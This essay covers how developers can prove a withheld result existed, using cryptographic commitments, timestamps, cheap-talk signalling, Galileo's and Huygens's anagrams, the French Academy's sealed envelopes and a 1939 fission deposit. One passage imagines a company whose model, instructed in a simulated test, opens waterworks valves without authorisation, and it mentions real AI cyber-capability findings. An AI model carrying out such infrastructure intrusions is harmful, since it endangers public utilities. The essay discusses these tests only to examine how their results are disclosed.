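# Sealed deposits and cryptographic commitments for proving that a withheld result existed

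## What a developer must prove about a result it will not publish

Sealed deposits and cryptographic commitments provide evidence that information existed at a certain time without disclosing it. Seventeenth-century astronomers scrambled their discoveries into anagrams, scientific academies kept sealed notes in their archives, and in 2026 the AI company Anthropic published short strings of characters computed from files that it kept private. Most of the older devices grew out of disputes over who had discovered something first, while the recent ones often concern findings that their holders announce, or at least record, but consider too dangerous to publish.

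Larkfield, an invented company, tests a new language model before release. In one test, staff connect the model to a simulated control system for a town's waterworks and tell it to open the valves without authorisation. It succeeds in 9 of 20 attempts. The staff write a forty-page report with the prompts, transcripts and scores. On 3 March, Larkfield announces that its model gave an alarming result in a test involving critical infrastructure, and that it will not publish the report because an attacker would learn the method from the transcripts. A journalist, a rival company, a regulator and the manager of a real waterworks read the announcement, but none of them sees the report.

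Real developers come close to this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' safety policies, quotes a policy in which the company promises to publish summaries of its evaluations without the sensitive details, and finds no requirement in it that third parties replicate the results. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), restricted access to roughly 50 organisations. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, the company's testers, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), reported that more than 99% of the software flaws they had found with the model were still unpatched. They therefore described several of the flaws only in general terms, and conceded that this made some of their claims "difficult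 to verify".

### Six questions

An outsider who reads Larkfield's announcement has six separate things to ask.

1. Did a document exist?
2. By what date did it exist?
3. Is the document that the developer shows later the same one?
4. Was it one of many?
5. Is its content true?
6. Is the result dangerous?

Suppose Larkfield publishes the report in September, after the control software's makers have fixed it. The staff may have written the whole report in August, when a rival announced something similar. They may have written a report in March that gave 1 success in 20, and somebody may have improved the figure since. Or Larkfield may have written sixty reports in March, on sixty different tests, and published the one that later events made impressive.

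Even if none of those suspicions is true, a report can still be wrong. The simulation may have logged an open valve whenever the program crashed, or the staff may have invented the transcripts. *Safety cases we can check together*, an essay on how outsiders might audit AI developers, argues that in ordinary safety testing no outsider can confirm that the inspected system is the one released, or that the transcript is complete. A true report may also describe nothing very dangerous. If the model got in with a factory password printed in the manual, anyone with the manual could have done the same, and the marginal danger of the result (the harm it makes possible beyond what available knowledge and tools already allow) is close to zero.

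Whether a result is true is a separate question from whether it is too dangerous to publish. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) separates descriptive claims, such as a score on a test, from normative ones, such as the claim that a model is safe enough to deploy. The paper is mostly about reassuring claims, but the distinction also applies to Larkfield's alarming one. That the model succeeded in nine of twenty attempts is a descriptive claim, while "too dangerous to publish" is a normative one that two competent people could disagree about even after reading the full report.

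### The locked box

Now suppose Larkfield locks its report in a steel box in March, leaves the box on a table in a public square, and keeps the key. The box is a commitment, a public token that fixes a secret document now so that others can check it later. The opening comes when Larkfield hands over the key and people read the report. Cryptographers use a similar picture. In *Trust but Verify* (2021), a paper on protecting the privacy of transport data, the sender locks a message in a box, gives the box away, and keeps the key until it is time to reveal the message.

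Two properties make the box useful. Hiding means that people in the square learn nothing about the report by examining the box. Binding means that Larkfield cannot open the box and produce a different report from the one it put in. A steel box is binding only if people watch it, since Larkfield has the key and could come back at night to swap the report. The digital version relies on arithmetic instead of watchers. The developer feeds the document *m* and a random value *r* into a public formula and publishes the output, σ = commit(*m*, *r*). To open the commitment, it releases *m* and *r*, and anyone can rerun the formula and check that the output is σ. Binding here means that nobody can feasibly find a different document *m*′ and a random value *r*′ that give the same σ. The random value is needed for hiding, because without it an outsider could guess the document and check the guess against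 σ.

No scheme can make both hiding and binding absolute, so a designer has to choose which one depends on the limits of present-day computers. *PROPYLA* (2017), a design for storing confidential data over long periods, uses commitments whose hiding would survive unlimited computing power and whose binding holds only while certain computations stay infeasible. Because a leak can't be undone, this seems the sensible choice for a hazardous result that may have to stay secret for decades.

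Dating is evidence, independent of the committer, that the commitment existed by a given time. Larkfield's own word that the box has stood there since March does not count, but a photograph of the square in a dated newspaper does. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) give the general rule in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*. To show that a document existed before a given moment, its holder must use it to cause an event that other people can observe. To show that it was created after a given moment, the holder must include in it information that nobody could have predicted earlier. They suggested newspaper advertisements for the observable event, because so many libraries keep newspapers that tampering is very difficult.

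Larkfield could instead give the report to a custodian, a third party that holds a sealed document or a key and vouches for when it arrived. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) considered an electronic version, a "digital safety-deposit box" to which clients send copies of their documents, and identified several problems with it. The custodian can read the document, lose the copy or misdate it, and nothing prevents it from colluding with a client to certify a false date. They also observed that a timestamp is generally evidence only that nobody has back-dated the document, because its author may have written it long before having it stamped. If Larkfield's model had already opened the valves the previous summer and the company withheld the result until March, the regulator could not detect the delay from a valid March timestamp.

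Completeness of the record is the assurance that outsiders can see every commitment made, including those never opened. Suppose Larkfield has left boxes in sixty squares and opens one in September. That box passes every check, but the people checking it don't know that the other fifty-nine exist. The traditional safeguard is the laboratory notebook, which Haber and Stornetta describe as having numbered, sewn-in pages with none left blank. Bayer and colleagues recommend a digital counterpart in which each entry depends on the one before, so that nobody can feasibly insert or remove an entry. Either safeguard covers only a single record, so neither would reveal a second notebook or a test that Larkfield ran and never wrote down.

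A commitment proves little until it is opened. Carlini and colleagues published hashes (short fixed-length values computed from files) for some of the flaws they could not describe, and noted that the hashes proved nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". Larkfield's box, too, might not contain a report.

### Reasons to withhold a result and still want proof

Priority is the motive that historians know best. Biagioli's *From ciphers to confidentiality* (2012) argues that much apparent secrecy among scientists and inventors was a defence against the risks of publishing, since the editor, referee or patent clerk who receives a claim could steal it. A published anagram registered what Biagioli calls "a claim of having a claim", a phrase quoted by the British Society for the History of Mathematics in *Scientific Challenges and Encryption of Discoveries in the 17th Century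 Rational Mechanics*. That account also describes a related worry in Christiaan Huygens's letters. In 1691 Huygens and Leibniz had both worked out the shape of a hanging chain, and Johann Bernoulli seemed to have done so as well. Huygens insisted that they exchange ciphers before solutions, because whoever showed his work second would otherwise be suspected of copying.

Hiding a discovery because it could hurt people may be older than any of this. BSHM credits Roger Bacon, in the thirteenth century, with concealing a recipe for gunpowder in an anagram. Bacon told his readers that they could find out by experiment whether he was writing riddles or plain truth. That is an odd way to handle a dangerous secret, since only readers who had already recovered the recipe could check the claim.

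A developer that finds a weakness in other people's systems usually wants the owners to act on it. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) describes a case at Google, where researchers had designed more efficient ways for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies. Publishing the designs would have shown attackers how to do it. Publishing unsupported figures was also risky, because a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence, and baseless estimates can themselves work as an attack by undermining it. The manager of the waterworks has a more ordinary version of the problem, because new control software costs money and an unsupported warning is easy to put off until next year's budget.

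Accountability is another reason, and it is the one Carlini and colleagues gave for publishing their hashes. A year from now, a regulator may want to know what Larkfield knew in March, and Larkfield may want to show that it has not rewritten the report since then. A sealed document helps the regulator only if the company has to open it or has promised to by some date. Otherwise the company can choose to open it only if the contents make the company look good.

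A laboratory may also withhold a result for less creditable reasons. *On closed-door AI safety research* lists reputational advantage as one possible reason why laboratories might hoard their safety findings. The journalist who reads Larkfield's announcement cannot tell whether the company withheld a result out of caution, hoarded one for its own benefit, or found nothing.

### Why a bare claim is weak evidence

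Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that are free to send and don't bind the sender. Imagine a second company, Brackwell, that never ran a waterworks test. Like Larkfield, it would like readers to think that its models are powerful and its staff responsible. If readers believed every announcement of an alarming result, Brackwell would issue the same announcement as Larkfield, since a press release costs both companies the same. Readers who understand this learn nothing from the announcement, because they would have seen it whether or not the company had run the test. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a result of this kind for a formal game in which every type of sender, honest or not, prefers the receiver to cooperate more. When messages in that game are free, the receiver's behaviour in equilibrium does not depend on what the senders say.

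That is an extreme case. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's classic 1982 model, as *The Confidence Game* (2026) summarises it, messages become less informative as the aims of sender and receiver diverge, and become uninformative only when those aims are far enough apart. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews work in which repeated dealings make cheap talk credible, and experiments in which people reveal more than the theory predicts. So a laboratory whose past warnings proved correct deserves more belief than Brackwell does. But a company puts little of its reputation at risk by issuing a warning that nobody will ever be able to check, because such a warning cannot damage its record.

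Larkfield could make its claim credible by giving something up only if the sacrifice would cost a company making the same claim falsely sufficiently more. This condition comes from Michael Spence's 1973 model, in which employers pay more to educated applicants. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) explains that the able sort themselves from the less able only if education costs the less able sufficiently more. Cancelling the model's release to show that Larkfield is serious would do the reverse of what Spence's argument requires, because a company with a mediocre model would lose less revenue than one with a better model.

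*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) recommends looking for "unfakeable" signals, which a sender can hardly produce unless what they indicate is true, and relying on cost where a signal could be faked. A commitment is easy to fake when it is made, because Brackwell can seal an empty deposit as easily as Larkfield can seal one containing a result, but it is hard to fake when it is opened, because Brackwell has no result to show. Much of a commitment's value therefore depends on a fixed opening date or a trusted reviewer who may look inside sooner.

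Some results may be too hazardous for either. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure for hazardous results. Authors may make a claim at full strength if the evidence is public, and a strong but qualified claim if a confidential panel has examined the evidence. If even confidential review is impossible, they may include the claim as context but may not use it to support a conclusion such as that a model has crossed a danger threshold. The rule covers any evaluation of autonomous cyber-offence, whatever its outcome, so it would apply to Larkfield's report if the company submitted it to the conference. It discounts true warnings as well as bluffs. That is reasonable for a scientific paper but less so for the waterworks manager, who might sensibly change a password on very weak evidence.

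The mechanisms people have used for withheld results differ in which of the six questions they settle. A state deposit is a filing with a government office, and a delayed release prevents the developer from controlling when the result is opened. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a secret meets an exact condition, the predicate, and reveals nothing else. It is the only one of the six mechanisms that works without an eventual opening, but it is only as sound as the program that checks it, as Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) demonstrated.

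| Mechanism | Did a document exist? | By what date? | Same document? | One of many? | True? | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram | Yes, a short one | Yes, if a recipient or printer dated it | Weakly: the letters may fit another sentence | No | No | No |
| Sealed envelope | Yes | As reliable as the custodian | As reliable as the seal and the custodian | Only if the custodian's register is public | No | No |
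| State deposit | Yes | Yes, by official record | Yes, by official copy | Only within that office | Only as far as an official examined it | Only as far as an official examined it |
| Hash with timestamp | Yes | Yes, as a latest date | Yes | Only if one public chain holds every hash | No | No |
| Delayed release | Yes | Only with independent dating | Yes, if the locked file was public from the start | Partly: the failures open too | No | No |
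| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes: a secret that meets the predicate | Only with independent dating | Only if the proof refers to a commitment | No | Yes, for the predicate alone | No |

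## Anagrams and ciphers as claims to a discovery

A seventeenth-century astronomer who wanted to claim a discovery without revealing it could write the finding as a short Latin sentence, scramble the letters, and send the result to colleagues. Some sorted the letters alphabetically instead, or just listed how many there were of each. All three versions convey only how often each letter occurs. Months or years later the discoverer released the sentence, and anyone who had kept the earlier message could check that the letter counts matched.

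Robert Hooke, the Royal Society's first curator of experiments, printed four such anagrams at the end of *A description of helioscopes, and some other instruments*, whose title page is dated 1676. One of them, headed "The True Theory of Elasticity or Springiness", was *ceiiinosssttuv*. The solution was *ut tensio, sic vis*, "as the extension, so the force", which means that stretching a spring twice as far takes twice the force. According to MacTutor's *Robert Hooke*, he had found an instance of this law in 1660 but announced it in general form only in 1678.

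### How many arrangements Hooke's letters have

Hooke's sentence has fourteen letters. If they were all different, there would be 14! ways to arrange them (14 × 13 × 12 and so on down to 1), or about 87 billion. But i and s each occur three times and t occurs twice. Hooke's Latin also treats u and v as one letter, which therefore occurs twice as well. Swapping two identical letters changes nothing, so the number of distinct arrangements is

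14! / (3! · 3! · 2! · 2!) = 87,178,291,200 / 144 = 605,404,800.

There are about 605 million possible arrangements, a little more than 2²⁹, so picking the right one at random is about as likely as correctly calling 29 coin tosses in a row. Nobody in 1676 could have written them all out. A program that tries ten million a second would finish in about a minute, and with a Latin word list it could discard nearly all the gibberish as it went.

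A rival who already suspected the answer could test his guess by hand, by writing it in Latin and comparing its letters with the anagram. He would have to hit on Hooke's wording, but an anagram lacks the random value that a modern commitment includes to stop people from testing guesses. Huygens used this in 1690, when he and Leibniz were comparing solutions for the shape of a hanging chain. He sent Leibniz an easy cipher, made partly of the first letters of words, and expected anyone who had solved the problem to be able to read it. BSHM reports that Leibniz deciphered it immediately and replied that one sign in the equation differed from his own.

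Longer sentences are harder to unscramble by brute force. Galileo's anagram about Saturn has 37 letters and roughly 1.2 × 10³³ arrangements.

### Kepler's moons of Mars

Galileo first looked at Saturn through a telescope in July 1610 and took it for three bodies in a row, almost touching. *The Study of Saturn's Rings 1610-1675* (Van Helden, 1970) recounts that Galileo sent the letters *smaismrmilmepoetaleumibunenugttauiras* to several people, including the astronomer Johannes Kepler. Kepler rearranged them into *Salve umbistineum geminatum Martia proles*, "Hail, twin companionship, children of Mars", which would mean that Mars had two moons. The physicist Orzel explains that Kepler had a reason to expect this, since two moons for Mars would complete a geometric progression between Earth's one and the four Galileo had just found around Jupiter. In England, Thomas Harriot tried to get a sentence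 about the Moon's shadow out of the same letters.

The Emperor also wanted to know what the letters meant, and on 13 November Galileo gave the solution: *Altissimum planetam tergeminum observavi*, "I have observed the highest planet to be triple". The highest planet was Saturn, the most distant one known.

Kepler's Latin is dubious, and *umbistineum* looks like a word he made up. But his line uses exactly the 37 letters Galileo sent, so anyone who checked it by counting letters would have had to accept it. The anagram was therefore not binding. If someone else had found moons around Mars, a dishonest Galileo could have claimed the discovery with the letters he had sent out about Saturn. Mars does have two moons, which astronomers discovered in 1877.

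Kepler also tried to solve Galileo's next anagram. In December 1610 Galileo hid his discovery that Venus has phases like the Moon's in a line of nearly proper Latin, *Haec immatura a me iam frustra leguntur o.y.*, or "these immature ones have already been read in vain by me", with two letters left over. The solution was *Cynthiae figuras aemulatur Mater Amorum*, "the Mother of Loves imitates the figures of Cynthia", meaning that Venus imitates the Moon. Italian Journal's *Men Who “See” Stars* gives Kepler's attempt as *macula rufa in Iove est gyratur mathem etc.*, about a red spot on Jupiter. This time his reading trails off with an *a*, an *m* and an *r* unused.

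Alternative readings are unavoidable once the sentences are long. The number of possible Latin sentences grows exponentially with length, while the number of possible combinations of letter counts grows much more slowly, so many sentences must share the same letters. Even Hooke's fourteen letters can be rearranged into *vis est sic unito*, passable Latin for "thus what is united has strength". A longer sentence is harder to find by search, but it also gives a dishonest author more alternative readings to claim later. Modern hash commitments avoid this trade-off because nobody can feasibly find a second document that matches the same hash.

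In 1668 the mathematician John Wallis asked for an international standard so that nobody could read a meaning into a cipher that its author had not intended. Huygens had already proposed some rules, including a maximum of 60 letters, although his own most famous anagram, from 1656, has 62.

Miscounted letters make the ambiguity worse, because a reader who accepts a wrong letter in the true solution would have to accept one in a false solution too. In a letter of 24 October 1676, written for Leibniz and addressed to Henry Oldenburg at the Royal Society, Isaac Newton concealed the basis of his calculus in an anagram. Purdue University transcribes it as 6a 2c d æ 13e 2f 7i 3l 9n 4o 4q 2r 4s 9t 12v x, while MathPages' *The Fundamental Anagram of Calculus* has 8t. The sentence, which Wallis later published, was *Data æquatione quotcunque fluentes quantitates involvente, fluxiones invenire, et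 vice versa* (given any equation involving changing quantities, to find their rates of change, and the reverse). It contains nine t's, as in Purdue's transcription. The anagram fits only the spelling *quotcunque*, because Newton listed no m and the variant *quotcumque*, which Purdue prints, has one.

Jacob Bernoulli used a cipher that kept the letters in order. In 1691 he announced that he had found the curve of a bent elastic beam, and hid its main property by shifting successive letters forward in the alphabet by one, three and six places in rotation, so that an *a* became *b*, *d* or *g* depending on its position. To cheat, he would have needed another plausible rule that turned the same string into a different statement. According to BSHM, the printed cipher contains three mistakes but can still be read. Somebody could guess the rule, however, and BSHM suggests that Bernoulli meant readers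 to be able to work it out with some effort. Nobody did before he published the key in 1694.

### Letters and books as evidence of the date

Galileo sent his anagram to correspondents in Brescia, Rome and Prague, and Kepler then printed it. Had Galileo kept it in his own desk, it would not have shown when he wrote it. BSHM cites Mario Biagioli, a historian of science, who observed that discoverers preferred to send anagrams to important people spread over a wide area. Presumably this made a false date harder to arrange, since several recipients would have had to lie. Galileo also fixed the meaning of his claim, which the anagram could not do, by describing Saturn's triple shape in plain words in a letter of 30 July 1610. The letter was meant for his patrons, the Medici, and he asked that it stay secret until he published. He wrote that they would know he had seen it first if somebody else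 found the same thing.

Huygens relied on print. Saturn had puzzled astronomers for decades because it sometimes seemed to have handles and at other times was perfectly round. In the winter of 1655–56 he worked out that a ring would explain both. His pamphlet *Nouvelle observation d'une lune de Saturne*, written in Latin and dated 5 March 1656, is mostly about a moon of Saturn that he had found the year before, but it ends with this:

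aaaaaaa ccccc d eeeee g h iiiiiii llll mm nnnnnnnnn oooo pp q rr s ttttt uuuuu

Huygens explained that anyone who believed he had made the same discovery would now have time to announce it, and that nobody could then accuse either man of borrowing from the other. According to KNAW's *Huygens’ discovery of a ring around Saturn*, no copy of the original pamphlet survives. Its text survives because a publisher added it that same month to the back of Pierre Borel's book on the invention of the telescope. Huygens gave the solution to the poet Jean Chapelain in a letter of 28 March 1658 and printed it in his *Systema Saturnium* in 1659: *Annulo cingitur, tenui, plano, nusquam cohaerente, ad eclipticam inclinato*. In English, it is surrounded by a thin, flat ring, nowhere touching, and inclined to the ecliptic (the plane of the Earth's orbit).

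The Royal Society's *Discoveries in anagrams* describes a sheet of fourteen anagrams that Huygens later sent to the Society in London, in 1669, for safekeeping and to secure his priority. He dated his letter 25 August by the English calendar, and the Society noted it at its meeting of 21 October. A sceptic relying on the minutes would have only Huygens's own date as evidence for the eight weeks in between.

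### What a matching sentence left open

Until the author of an anagram revealed its solution, readers could not be sure that it had one. When Huygens circulated an earlier anagram in June 1655 to claim the discovery of a moon of Saturn, Wallis replied with his own anagram, supposedly about an English discovery of the same moon. On 1 January 1659, Wallis admitted that his anagram was a hoax and had no solution. For more than three years, Huygens could not tell this from its letters. Hooke never revealed the solution to his anagram about the best shape for an arch, and readers had to wait decades for it.

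A genuine anagram could also encode a mistaken claim. The letters of Galileo's Saturn anagram matched his sentence exactly, but the sentence was wrong. The two bodies he reported beside the planet were a ring that his telescope could not resolve. They vanished in 1612, when the ring turned edge-on to the Earth. Galileo, who had recently assured a correspondent that no change would ever be seen in them, wondered in print whether Saturn had devoured his children or his lenses had deceived him all along.

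Short sentences also omit details that matter. In July 1610 Galileo wrote that Saturn's three bodies lay along the zodiac, but by November he had decided they were tilted slightly away from it. His anagram did not mention their direction, so it fitted both versions.

The sentence also left out the evidence. Van Helden notes that Huygens had never seen anything resembling a ring when he proposed one. The handles had been very narrow in 1655 and had then disappeared, and he inferred the ring partly from the motion of the moon he had found. In the 1656 pamphlet he also predicted, in plain language, that the handles would return by the end of April, as a test of his undisclosed hypothesis. They were still missing in June, and observers saw them again only in October. A reader with only the pamphlet could see that the forecast had failed, but could not tell whether the hypothesis was wrong or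 Huygens had only misjudged the timing. Astronomers could debate the hypothesis only after Huygens published his observations, diagrams and reasoning in 1659, and Van Helden dates full acceptance of the ring to about 1670.

Newton's anagram, once decoded, states a problem that he claimed he could solve but gives no method for solving it. People still used the correspondence as evidence in the later dispute over who had invented calculus. In a draft transcribed by The Newton Project, Newton recalled that Wallis had written in 1695 that Newton had explained the method to Leibniz in his letters of 1676. The letters did contain a good deal of other mathematics in plain text, but "explained" overstates what the anagram disclosed.

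### Why discoverers used anagrams and later gave them up

Fear of theft was one reason to publish discoveries as anagrams or ciphers, though Biagioli argues in *From ciphers to confidentiality* that no procedure for registering a claim can remove the risk entirely. Hooke had come to distrust the Royal Society's register, and BSHM adds that print shops and journal editors leaked information. He tried to reduce the risk by printing anagrams in his own book, which let him register discoveries without trusting any of them. Jan Golinski suggests that such ciphers were also a way to make knowledge private property, an idea Hooke believed in.

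Discoverers also wanted time to finish their work. Bernoulli promised his solution by the next harvest festival but took three years, during which he found around fifty properties of his curve. Galileo may also have used an anagram to answer a critic. In *The Anatomy of Galileo's Anagram* (2024), Reeves reads the Venus anagram, with its awkward *o* and *y*, as a calculated reply to the Neapolitan writer Giambattista della Porta, who had challenged Galileo's claims about the telescope.

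The decline of anagrams is harder to document. Biagioli describes a series of systems for registering priority, each of which defined priority differently, and BSHM places the anagram in a period when copyrights and patents were still at an early stage. Huygens's 1669 deposit suggests how institutions could have made anagrams unnecessary. Once a learned society was willing to receive and date a document, an author needed to scramble it only to hide its contents from the society itself. The sealed notes that academies later accepted gave similar protection and had room for the whole argument.

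Mathematicians were still writing ciphers in 1744, when Leonhard Euler sent Christian Goldbach one that he thought would be hard to break. A historian solved it in 1953 by counting letter frequencies and found that it contained a passage from Julius Caesar.

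## Sealed envelopes at the French Academy of Sciences

A *pli cacheté* is a sealed envelope that an author leaves with the French Academy of Sciences in Paris as evidence of what they knew on a certain date. The Academy accepts the envelope without reading it. The author can later ask the Academy to open it, and if nobody asks, the Academy opens it after a hundred years. The author has to trust this one institution instead of various correspondents.

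Scientists gave the Academy sealed packets before it had a regular procedure for them. In 1696 Johann Bernoulli challenged other mathematicians to find the path along which a body slides fastest from one point to a lower one. The Marquis de l'Hospital left a sealed packet with the Academy's secretary on 16 March 1697, then opened it on 13 April and read out his solution, according to minutes quoted in Pour la Science (2013) by the president and a former president of the commission that opens the envelopes. In 1701 Bernoulli sent a packet of his own, about a problem his brother Jacob had set on curves that enclose the greatest possible area. He asked the Academy not to open it until Jacob's solutions had appeared, but he had not solved the problem correctly himself.

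The regular series of envelopes begins in 1735. One of the Academy's main duties at the time was to examine machines, and between 1666 and 1735 it approved 377 of them. Approval gave inventors an exclusive right to exploit their machines. An envelope could protect an inventor who was not ready to have a machine examined. The first one that the commission opened, in October 1976, begins with the author's fear that the workman building his machines would give away the design. A law of 1844 ended this commercial use. Under that law, a sealed memoir no longer counted against somebody else's patent if the Academy opened the memoir after the patent application.

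By 2012 the Academy had received more than 18,000 envelopes. It received about 6 a year until 1830, about 95 a year from then until 1983, and an average of 48 a year since 1991. Many of the depositors from 1760 to 1960 were engineers, doctors or professors, and about 280 were artisans. The Connexion's *France's sealed scientific secrets are unlocked 100 years after submission* quotes an official in charge of the archives, who said that the Academy now receives around 50 a year, almost all from people outside universities and research institutions.

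### From deposit to opening

The Académie des sciences' *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004) sets out the procedure. The author writes a name and address, and optionally a title, on an envelope no larger than 38 by 25 by 1.5 centimetres, which holds more than a hundred sheets of paper. Sealing wax is optional, but the Academy refuses adhesive tape, presumably because someone could peel it off and stick it back. The author puts the envelope inside a second one, with a letter asking the Academy's perpetual secretaries, its senior officers, to accept it. No author may deposit more than two envelopes a year.

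When the Academy accepts an envelope, its staff write the date and a serial number on the envelope, in a special register, and on a receipt sent to the author. An author who alters his receipt will be caught when the Academy compares it with the register. To backdate a deposit, he would need help from someone inside the archives, who would have to find a gap in the numbering.

The envelope stays in the archives until someone with the right to request it does so. An author who wants it back sends a signed request with the receipt. The Academy writes the date of withdrawal on the envelope and in the register, then returns the envelope unopened. The register shows the deposit and the withdrawal, but nobody at the Academy learns what the envelope contained.

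To have an envelope opened, the author sends a signed request with the original receipt. The Academy waits at least two years after the deposit before opening an envelope, and it returns withdrawn envelopes unopened. Its 2025 internal regulations keep both rules. Under the 2004 rules, the commission on sealed envelopes opens the envelope, reads the contents, may consult outside experts, and tells the author its decision. It may recommend that the Academy publish the contents with a commentary. The opened papers remain in the archives.

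An author's death makes the commitment irrevocable. The heirs can ask for the envelope to be opened but cannot withdraw it, which seems right, since they might otherwise remove a document that embarrassed the family. If several people made the deposit together, all must sign any request, and once one has died the survivors cannot withdraw the envelope either.

The hundred-year rule dates from the 1970s. Before then, only authors and their families could ask for an opening, and since few of them did, unopened envelopes piled up for more than two centuries. The Academy set up its commission in 1976 to work through them. Archivists now open the envelopes and sort the contents, then pass them to specialists, who often find that the idea was unproductive or that someone else has since developed it further. The Academy also reserves the right to destroy whatever it sees fit after a hundred years.

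Pour la Science suggests that depositors rarely asked for their envelopes to be opened because they only needed them if somebody challenged their priority. Louis Pasteur deposited one on 26 July 1869, about a disease of silkworms, "to rule out any debate over priority". He wrote it in a hurry to refute an Austrian paper on the same disease, which he had read six days earlier. No dispute followed, he never asked for the envelope, and the Academy opened it in 1988. It would not have helped him much in a dispute, because he deposited it eleven days after the Austrians published. It could show what he thought of their work, but not that his findings came before theirs.

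### Lavoisier and Doeblin

In 1772, Antoine Lavoisier used a sealed note to protect an idea that he had only half worked out. He had found that sulphur and phosphorus gain weight when they burn, and he attributed the gain to air that combined with them. Most chemists of the time thought that a burning substance gave something off. Lavoisier was right that the added weight came from the air, but he did not yet know that only one part of the air, which he later named oxygen, was responsible. Because he sealed the note before his theory was complete, historians can separate what he understood in 1772 from what he worked out in the following years.

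Wolfgang Doeblin's envelope held a sound result that went unnoticed for a long time. Doeblin, a German-born mathematician, was serving in the French army when the Second World War began. At the front he filled notebooks with work on Kolmogorov's equation, which describes how the probability of finding a drifting particle at each position changes over time. He sent the work, "Sur l'équation de Kolmogoroff", to the Academy under seal in February 1940 and died a few months later.

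The Academy opened the envelope in 2000. Under the hundred-year rule, it would otherwise have stayed sealed until 2040. According to The Connexion, a historian noticed that Doeblin had mentioned the envelope in a letter to a friend, and Doeblin's brother, who was his heir, learned of it and agreed to the opening. Mathematicians then recognised Doeblin as a forerunner in the subject. The evidence for his priority was unusually good, because he died in 1940 and could not have borrowed from anything published later, and the Academy had held his manuscript for the whole sixty years. But while the envelope was sealed, nobody else could use his mathematics, and other people solved the equation and received the credit for it.

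### A chain reaction under seal

Some scientists used envelopes to keep military secrets. In 1885 the physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey, a specialist in high-speed photography, deposited one on how to train marksmen to hit moving targets, intended only for the benefit of the French army. In 1939 Frédéric Joliot, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, a team at the Collège de France in Paris, used one to keep a far more serious secret.

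When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split and release a large amount of energy. Scientists in Germany and Scandinavia had identified this process, called fission, a few months earlier. If the splitting nucleus also releases neutrons, those can split other nuclei and start a chain reaction.

Nesvizhevsky and Villain (2017), in *The discovery of the neutron and its consequences (1930–1940)*, describe how the French team, working with the physicist Francis Perrin, tested this. They put a source of neutrons at the centre of a copper sphere standing in a tank of water, and compared the number of neutrons when the sphere held uranium oxide, water, or a mixture of the two. With uranium the number rose sharply. Suppose that each neutron in such an apparatus leads on average to *k* new ones in the next generation. A single neutron from the source then produces, counting itself,

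1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

neutrons in all, as long as *k* is less than 1. If *k* is 0.8, for example, the total is five. Once the source is gone, the reaction dies out. If *k* reaches 1 the sum has no limit, and the reaction can keep itself going without a source. The team estimated that each fission released 3.5 neutrons, give or take 0.7. The modern figure is 2.41, a little outside their margin. Even 3.5 neutrons per fission did not guarantee a *k* of 1, because many neutrons escape from the apparatus or disappear into nuclei without splitting them.

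At first the team published its findings. The historian Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had already persuaded the British government to keep his patent on chain reactions secret, tried to stop them. At the end of March 1939, he and a colleague cabled Paris to propose that physicists send their papers to journals as usual. The journals would certify who had discovered what but delay printing the papers. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. This was close to a system of sealed deposits, with the journal editors as custodians.

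The French refused. They had seen an American news report that wrongly suggested others had already announced the same discovery. They doubted that every laboratory would keep to the plan, and if a rival published first they might lose both the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. Joliot also disliked secrecy on principle. On 7 April they sent *Nature* their estimate of the number of neutrons per fission. It appeared on 22 April and convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office.

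After war broke out in September, physicists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. Europhysics News (2009) mentions that Joliot's team deposited a sealed letter with the Academy once the war had begun. Most of the groundwork was public by then, so the letter presumably dealt with the team's main unpublished conclusion. According to Weart, this conclusion was that a self-sustaining reactor would work if somebody could find a suitable moderator, a material that slows neutrons, making them more likely to split uranium, without absorbing too many of them.

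That conclusion was correct. The team hoped to use heavy water, in which a rarer, heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind. Heavy water works as a moderator, but it was extremely hard to get. In the spring of 1940, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson, at Columbia University in New York, found by measurement that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi's group used graphite, a form of carbon, in the first self-sustaining reactor, which it started in Chicago in December 1942.

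The French physicists were less far-sighted about weapons. They thought an atomic bomb would need many tons of natural uranium, and expected power stations to come long before it. They had not considered separating out the rare isotope uranium-235 in quantity, and nobody had yet discovered plutonium. In May 1940 Louis Turner at Princeton worked out that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that should itself undergo fission. This was plutonium, which offered the easiest route to a bomb. So the sealed letter's instructions for a reactor were more dangerous in June 1940 than they had been the previous autumn. A panel of experts who read the letter on the day of the deposit could reasonably have taken it for a plan to generate electricity.

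The opened letter could prove that the team had reached its conclusions by the date in the register, but not that the team was first. Weart credits Szilard, Werner Heisenberg in Germany and several Soviet groups with the same idea between June 1939 and February 1940. Szilard sent a paper on reactors to the *Physical Review* in February 1940 and asked the journal not to print it. The team's letter, from the autumn of 1939, is older than that manuscript, but either side may have had the idea well before writing it down. The letter also could not prove that a reactor would work, since that depended on measurements nobody had yet made.

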